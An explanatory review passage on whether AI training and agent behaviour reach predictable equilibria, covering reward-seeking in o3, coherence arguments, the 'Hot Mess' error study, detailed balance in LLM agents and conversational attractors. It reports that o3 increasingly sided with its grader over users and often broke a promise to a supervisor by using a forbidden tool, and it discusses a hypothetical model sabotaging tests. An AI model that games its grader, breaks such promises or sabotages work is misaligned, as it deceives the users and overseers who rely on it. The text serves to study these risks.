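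Some jumps in performance come from the way people measure it. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 90 to 99 percent, and a test counts an answer as correct only if all 50 of its tokens are right. The score then climbs from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent, although the model improved gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent leaps in language models' abilities had this explanation.

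In physics, the theory of a phase transition predicts the conditions that produce it, such as the temperature at which water boils at a given pressure. The experiments on misaligned models located the change in training runs that had already gone through it. Calling it a phase transition describes its shape but doesn't yet help anyone predict when a model's goals will change.

### Reward-seeking during a training run

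Even if motives that earn the same reward can't be told apart at the end of training, researchers can measure which one is gaining during a run. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety company) and OpenAI did this for a version of OpenAI's o3 model that received no safety training. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

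The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model might recognize the test if they simply told it what the grader wanted. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite style. In a second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If both copies followed the grader's preference, they would write code in different styles.

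The test needed to set the grader against users. In early trials with documents about a single authority, a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that fictional EU laws required, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law. The test with two opposed authorities did better. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please. On three other tests, it failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

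Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to o3 at four stages of its reinforcement learning. On average across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented laws. The increase was clear on some tests but small and mixed on others.

They also had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

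| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Better absorption of the documents by late models does not easily explain the trend, because it should also have sharpened their response to conflicts between users and leadership, and those results changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations and found none that accounted for the trend. The models' written reasoning would have been a poor guide to this trend, since the early and late versions both mentioned the grader in about 30 percent of transcripts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

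The result may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so both results can be right. Together they are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning turns every model into a reward-seeker at the same rate, but they don't explain why the models differ.

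### How a trait spreads

Tracking how training makes some traits more common might provide an explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures behind such changes. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

The simplest pressure is selection. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Let s₁ be the average reward of attempts with the trait and s₀ the average reward of those without it. In the simplest model, p changes at the rate

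p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀).

Biologists use the replicator equation to model competition between two types of organism. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy version for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. In that version, the growth in one solution's probability also depends on the rewards of other solutions, because an update that makes one solution more probable can raise or lower the probability of the others.

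*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model that van der Weij commented on in draft, adds learning. An AI may solve a task by working out what the grader wants (reward-seeking) or by using a method specific to the task. With practice it can become perfect at either, so the final reward favors neither. Reward-seeking can still become dominant if it works better at first or if the AI improves at it faster.

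A simplified version shows how much the result depends on the path training takes. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts begin with reasoning about the grader, and that attempts with this trait earn 0.2 more on average. The log-odds of the trait, ln(p/(1 − p)), initially rise at a rate of 0.2. If the model learns the ordinary method so quickly that the advantage shrinks by a factor of e every 10 units of time, the log-odds rise by 2 in total, and the trait levels off at about 7 percent of attempts. If the advantage takes ten times as long to fade, the log-odds rise by 20, and practically every attempt ends up with the trait, although both models end up with perfect scores.

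The main hypothesis of *Physics of RL* is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because habits can carry over from one environment to another. Suppose that training which strengthens reasoning about the grader in one environment also strengthens it a tenth as much in every other environment, while the ordinary methods don't carry over at all. With 11 environments, the total rise in log-odds doubles to 4, and reward-seeking reaches about 36 percent. With 31 environments, the rise is 8 and reward-seeking reaches about 97 percent. With fixed compute, adding environments also leaves less practice for each ordinary method, so the advantage of reward-seeking lasts longer.

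In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, which use a fuller model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win when there were more environments. On a plot with both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing was close to a straight line. This pattern appeared only when reward-seeking had an average advantage in skill and carried over at least as well as the ordinary methods. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that also thinks about the grader.

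A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably carries over between environments too. Varied training should favor useful general skills by the same mechanism, and perhaps also a general habit of working out what the user wants. Predicting that training will favor reward-seeking over such a habit requires knowing that reward-seeking gets more reward. That will happen mainly where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, and developers can reduce the advantage by correcting the grader.

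The hope in the post is that most details of training will turn out not to matter and a few quantities will determine the result, as happens for many physical systems near a phase transition. The post describes existing training runs as too complicated to test this, and suggests building small models in which researchers can measure or even set the initial advantage, the speed of learning and the carry-over. Van der Weij and colleagues have since tested their own framework on reinforcement learning pipelines.

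Another way to test whether training reaches a unique equilibrium is to change the order of the tasks. If it does reach one, a model trained on the same tasks in reverse order would end up the same. On the selection account, a model should be less likely to become a reward-seeker if it masters ordinary methods on tasks where thinking about the grader earns no extra reward before it meets tasks where such thinking does.

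## Equilibrium in the behavior of agents

Even if training doesn't reach an equilibrium, the behavior of the agents it produces might settle into a form that is predictable without knowing their details. Currency markets work this way. Suppose a dollar buys 0.90 euros, a euro buys 0.85 pounds and a pound buys 1.35 dollars. A trader who takes $1,000 around this loop comes back with $1,032.75. Such trades move the exchange rates until the loop returns exactly what went in, which economists call the no-arbitrage condition. A single value for each currency then determines all three rates, whoever the traders are.

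Similarly, according to a well-known argument about AI, agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources, so capable agents will come to have consistent ones. They would then act as if they maximize expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a fair coin toss that gains 10 units of utility or loses 4 has an expected utility of 3.

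### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and $100. Someone offers it B, then C, then A again. It accepts each time, and now has A and $97. After 33 rounds of these swaps, it has A and $1.

No set of scores for A, B and C could make every swap an improvement, because the third swap leads back to the start. A theorem in decision theory extends this idea to gambles. An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility when its preferences meet four conditions:

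- Completeness: it can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when that chance is low enough.

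Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a fault in each step of the argument. Philosophers have money pumps for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not for those that violate continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of a bad outcome and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

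Bales also doubts that capable agents would remove every inconsistency. An exploitable preference does no harm until someone exploits it, and a swindler can cheat even a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it. Consistency also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and calculating expected utility over finely described possibilities is computationally intractable. Company boards survive fierce competition even though majority voting can give them cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

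The comparison with currencies also fails because arbitrage moves the exchange rates that made it profitable, but taking an agent's money doesn't change its preferences. Something else, such as further training, has to change them.

Bales's last objection matters most for predicting goals. The agent that paid $3 to get A back might value having B at noon, C at one o'clock and A at two, in which case it maximized its utility perfectly. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, so the theorem can't be used to predict anything until someone limits which functions the agent could have. Those limits have to come from another source, as do the preferences in a free energy model.

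Defenders can instead make the weaker claim, which Bales thinks plausible, that pressure to be capable pushes agents toward consistency, especially in situations they often meet. An inconsistent agent can lose resources even without an opponent. For example, a program that keeps moving files from one server to a second, then a third, then back to the first uses resources on every transfer. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that, however coherent today's models are, coherence is closely tied to the ability to plan and adapt, because a large group of AI geniuses couldn't finish a long project without it. This is a good reason to expect competence at long tasks, but not to expect that the system will want to pursue any particular ones.

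### Preferences of language models

Researchers can check some of the conditions directly by asking language models to choose between options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between investment portfolios and found transitivity scores ranging from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. But the models' choices between two options depended on what else was available, and some models favored an option because of its position in the list.

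*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to the choices of each of seven models. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, so a ranking that predicts a model's stated preferences may not predict what the model works for.

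*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a harder test, in which one option is repeatedly improved. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, but models did not reliably do so. The paper tentatively suggests that smaller models distilled from larger ones may be more coherent than the originals, contrary to the argument that more capable models are more coherent.

Occasional inconsistency might only be noise around one underlying ranking. If so, whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z at least half the time, X should beat Z at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. The board breaks this rule if it picks one director at random for each decision: X beats Y two-thirds of the time and Y beats Z two-thirds of the time, but X beats Z only one-third of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of the rule in every model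 and dataset it tested. No single ranking with independent random noise could explain them, so these models may behave more like the board than like any one director.

### Random and systematic errors

If capable agents become coherent, their mistakes might become more systematic too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

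Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is right, so the error is all variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the model that always answers 12 and 1 for the one that alternates.

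They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, models that their developers have since replaced. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was also true among attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half of those attempts than in the shorter half, though accuracy was about the same.

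As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

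Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replies that the measure doesn't show how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet its errors are almost entirely incoherent. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Another reply defended the result on task length as extremely robust.

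*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that result. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

Inconsistent errors can also come from a consistent goal. Suppose a model has the goal of sabotaging software and breaks one of ten tests, chosen at random, on every attempt. Each test passes 90 percent of the time, so the average error is 0.1, of which 0.1² = 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. By this measure, the saboteur is 90 percent incoherent. In the comments, one of the researchers says that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, but that is true only if the measured outcome is the one the schemer is trying to bring about.

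Hägele and colleagues also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds, because systems that optimize a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems. This is another counting argument. RobertM answers it with a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that produce grammatical English have measure zero too. The researcher accepted this and said the point was that developers have to work for every such property. Developers do that work, so the count doesn't show which property they will achieve first.

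### A loop of three states

Physicists have proposed another kind of regularity in how agents move from one state to the next. An agent with three states in a ring might move clockwise with probability 0.6 at each step, move counterclockwise with probability 0.3, and otherwise stay put. In the long run, it spends a steady third of its time in each state. But between any two neighboring states, 20 percent of all steps go clockwise and only 10 percent go counterclockwise, while detailed balance would require the two to be equal.

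If detailed balance held, each state f would have a number V(f), called its potential, such that

ln [P(f→g)/P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g),

where P(f→g) is the probability of moving from f to g. In the ring, every clockwise step would have to lower the potential by ln 2, or 0.69. After three steps the agent would be back where it started with a potential 2.08 lower, which is impossible. The agent with the money pump had the same problem with its scores, and currencies have it when a loop is profitable. In all three cases, a single number for each item exists only if the steps around every loop cancel out.

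### Detailed balance in language model agents

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, report that agents built on language models come close to detailed balance. They conjecture that this is a general law, and that models have implicitly learned a potential rather than sets of rules and strategies.

In the simplest task, letters are numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, and a valid word's letters add up to 100. The model receives one valid word, such as WIZARDS, and must produce another, such as BUZZY. Three models each made about 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 distinct valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. In a further test with 100 starting words, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps.

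To estimate the potential, Song and colleagues choose the values of V that minimize

Σ P(f→g) exp(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2),

summed over the observed moves. A move to a higher potential adds more to this sum than a move to a lower one. They call the method a least action principle, after a principle in mechanics. If two states exchange moves only with each other, the minimum satisfies the equation for detailed balance exactly, whatever the two probabilities are. Only loops can therefore put detailed balance to the test. Claude's moves provide no such test, because all of its two-way moves connect ATTITUDE to one of three other words.

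Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words where GPT-5 Nano moved in both directions between every pair. For each triplet, they compared the probabilities of going around the loop in the two directions, and the two probabilities agreed within sampling error.

The researchers also studied a more complicated agent that uses several language models to propose formulas for a dataset. Its states are formulas, and the researchers recorded 50,228 moves among 7,484 formulas. The two sides of the equation for detailed balance had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then searched for an explicit rule that calculates the potential from features of a formula, such as its complexity. Under the best rule, which has 49 parameters, 69.56 percent of the moves with a probability above 5 percent lowered the potential and 25.83 percent raised it.

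A correlation is hard to judge on its own, because fitting a potential produces some correlation even in random data. Song and colleagues therefore calculated two comparison values for each task. They got the low value by redirecting moves at random, and the high value by simulating, with the same number of samples, an agent that obeys detailed balance.

| Task | Two-way pairs | Correlation | With random moves | With exact balance |
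|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Meaningless number strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless number strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

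The agents with meaningless states show that detailed balance does not hold automatically. But the three extra tasks, which used Qwen2.5-72B, are only weak evidence for a general law, because two of them have very few pairs and the five-letter words are closer to the meaningless strings than to the formulas.

### One-way moves

The equation uses the probability of moving in each direction between two states, so the correlation leaves out every pair with moves in only one direction. For the formula agent, that excludes 18,935 pairs and keeps about 1,373, or 7 percent. The machine that lights its red, green and blue lamps in a fixed order would contribute no two-way pairs and no triplets, although it clearly violates detailed balance.

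Many of the one-way pairs are probably undersampled. The formula agent made fewer than seven recorded moves per state on average, and a move with a 5 percent probability has about a 70 percent chance of not appearing in seven attempts. Song and colleagues checked the one-way pairs separately, reasoning that the missing move must be rare enough to have gone unrecorded. Most pairs passed, but most of them involved a move seen only once. If both states have seven recorded moves, such a pair passes as long as the observed move goes downhill.

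When the researchers kept only states with at least 50 recorded moves, the correlation fell to 0.82 over 615 pairs. That is still high, so poor sampling doesn't explain the whole result. A better test would be to pick a few dozen states in advance and sample each thousands of times, so that a missing return move would be evidence that the move is rare.

### Whether the potential is a goal

Suppose a model ignores the word it receives and picks its answer with fixed probabilities, such as 0.5 for ATTITUDE and 0.1 for DISCIPLINE. It then produces ATTITUDE followed by DISCIPLINE 5 percent of the time, exactly as often as the reverse. Detailed balance holds, and a word's potential is minus the logarithm of its probability. Detailed balance still holds if the model also favors words that resemble the one it received, as long as resemblance is symmetric. These two preferences could therefore produce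 much of what Song and colleagues found, even if the model doesn't track how far it is from a goal.

The potential also applies to only one task, whereas a goal would have to carry over to other situations. ATTITUDE has the lowest potential for Claude when the letters must add up to 100, but the word would not be allowed if the target were 101. Song and colleagues call the potential task-specific and note that formulas with a low potential don't necessarily fit the data better.

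Purposeful behavior usually violates detailed balance. A male fruit fly courting a female turns toward her, taps her, extends a wing and sings, and a film of this would look wrong in reverse. In *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) therefore treat detailed balance as the null hypothesis for animals, because it is the case in which behavior is least like a sequence. They measure departures from it with the entropy production rate, which is zero under detailed balance and 0.3 bits per step for the three-state ring above. In a model fitted to freely moving mice, the rate was above zero in all five of the animals' internal states, and about twice as high in the social engagement state as in the others.

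A software agent that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the result is more like the fly than the word game. Detailed balance is therefore least likely to hold for the agents whose goals matter most.

### Conversations between models

Two copies of a model left to talk to each other often drift toward the same themes. In 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and near silence.

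Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for this state in seven other models, using five 60-message conversations for each. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The state is therefore not limited to one developer's models, and models from the same developer can differ.

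One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly strengthens the traits in the message it receives. If a trait starts in 5 percent of replies and every reply raises its odds by 10 percent, it appears in about 48 percent of replies after 30 rounds. A weak tendency can therefore become common over a long conversation without either copy aiming for it.

In the mathematics of dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push. Lopez-Sola and colleagues opened every conversation with "Hello!" and the same open-ended framing prompt, so their experiment shows that the theme recurs, but not whether it would recur with a different opening.

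Ko and Geiping (2026) varied the starting point more in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. Copies of the same model tended to end in a region characteristic of that model, even when they weren't assigned sides. Repeated runs also ended in similar places.

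Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat a value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score is always above 1, because the average distance already includes both models' spread. Two models whose replies occupy identical regions would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that.

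The debates between different models are more informative about what the word "attractor" adds. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward where its partner ends up when it debates a copy of itself, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. Knowing where each model ends up with its own copy therefore helps to predict a debate between different models, though the models also moved a long way in directions that neither endpoint explains.

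These are predictions about style and subject, and a recurring theme need not reflect a goal. Researchers could test for a goal by giving one of the copies a practical task partway through the conversation. If it neglected the task to bring the conversation back to gratitude and silence, that would be evidence of steering. If it did the task, the theme would be what the conversation drifts toward when the copies have nothing else to do.
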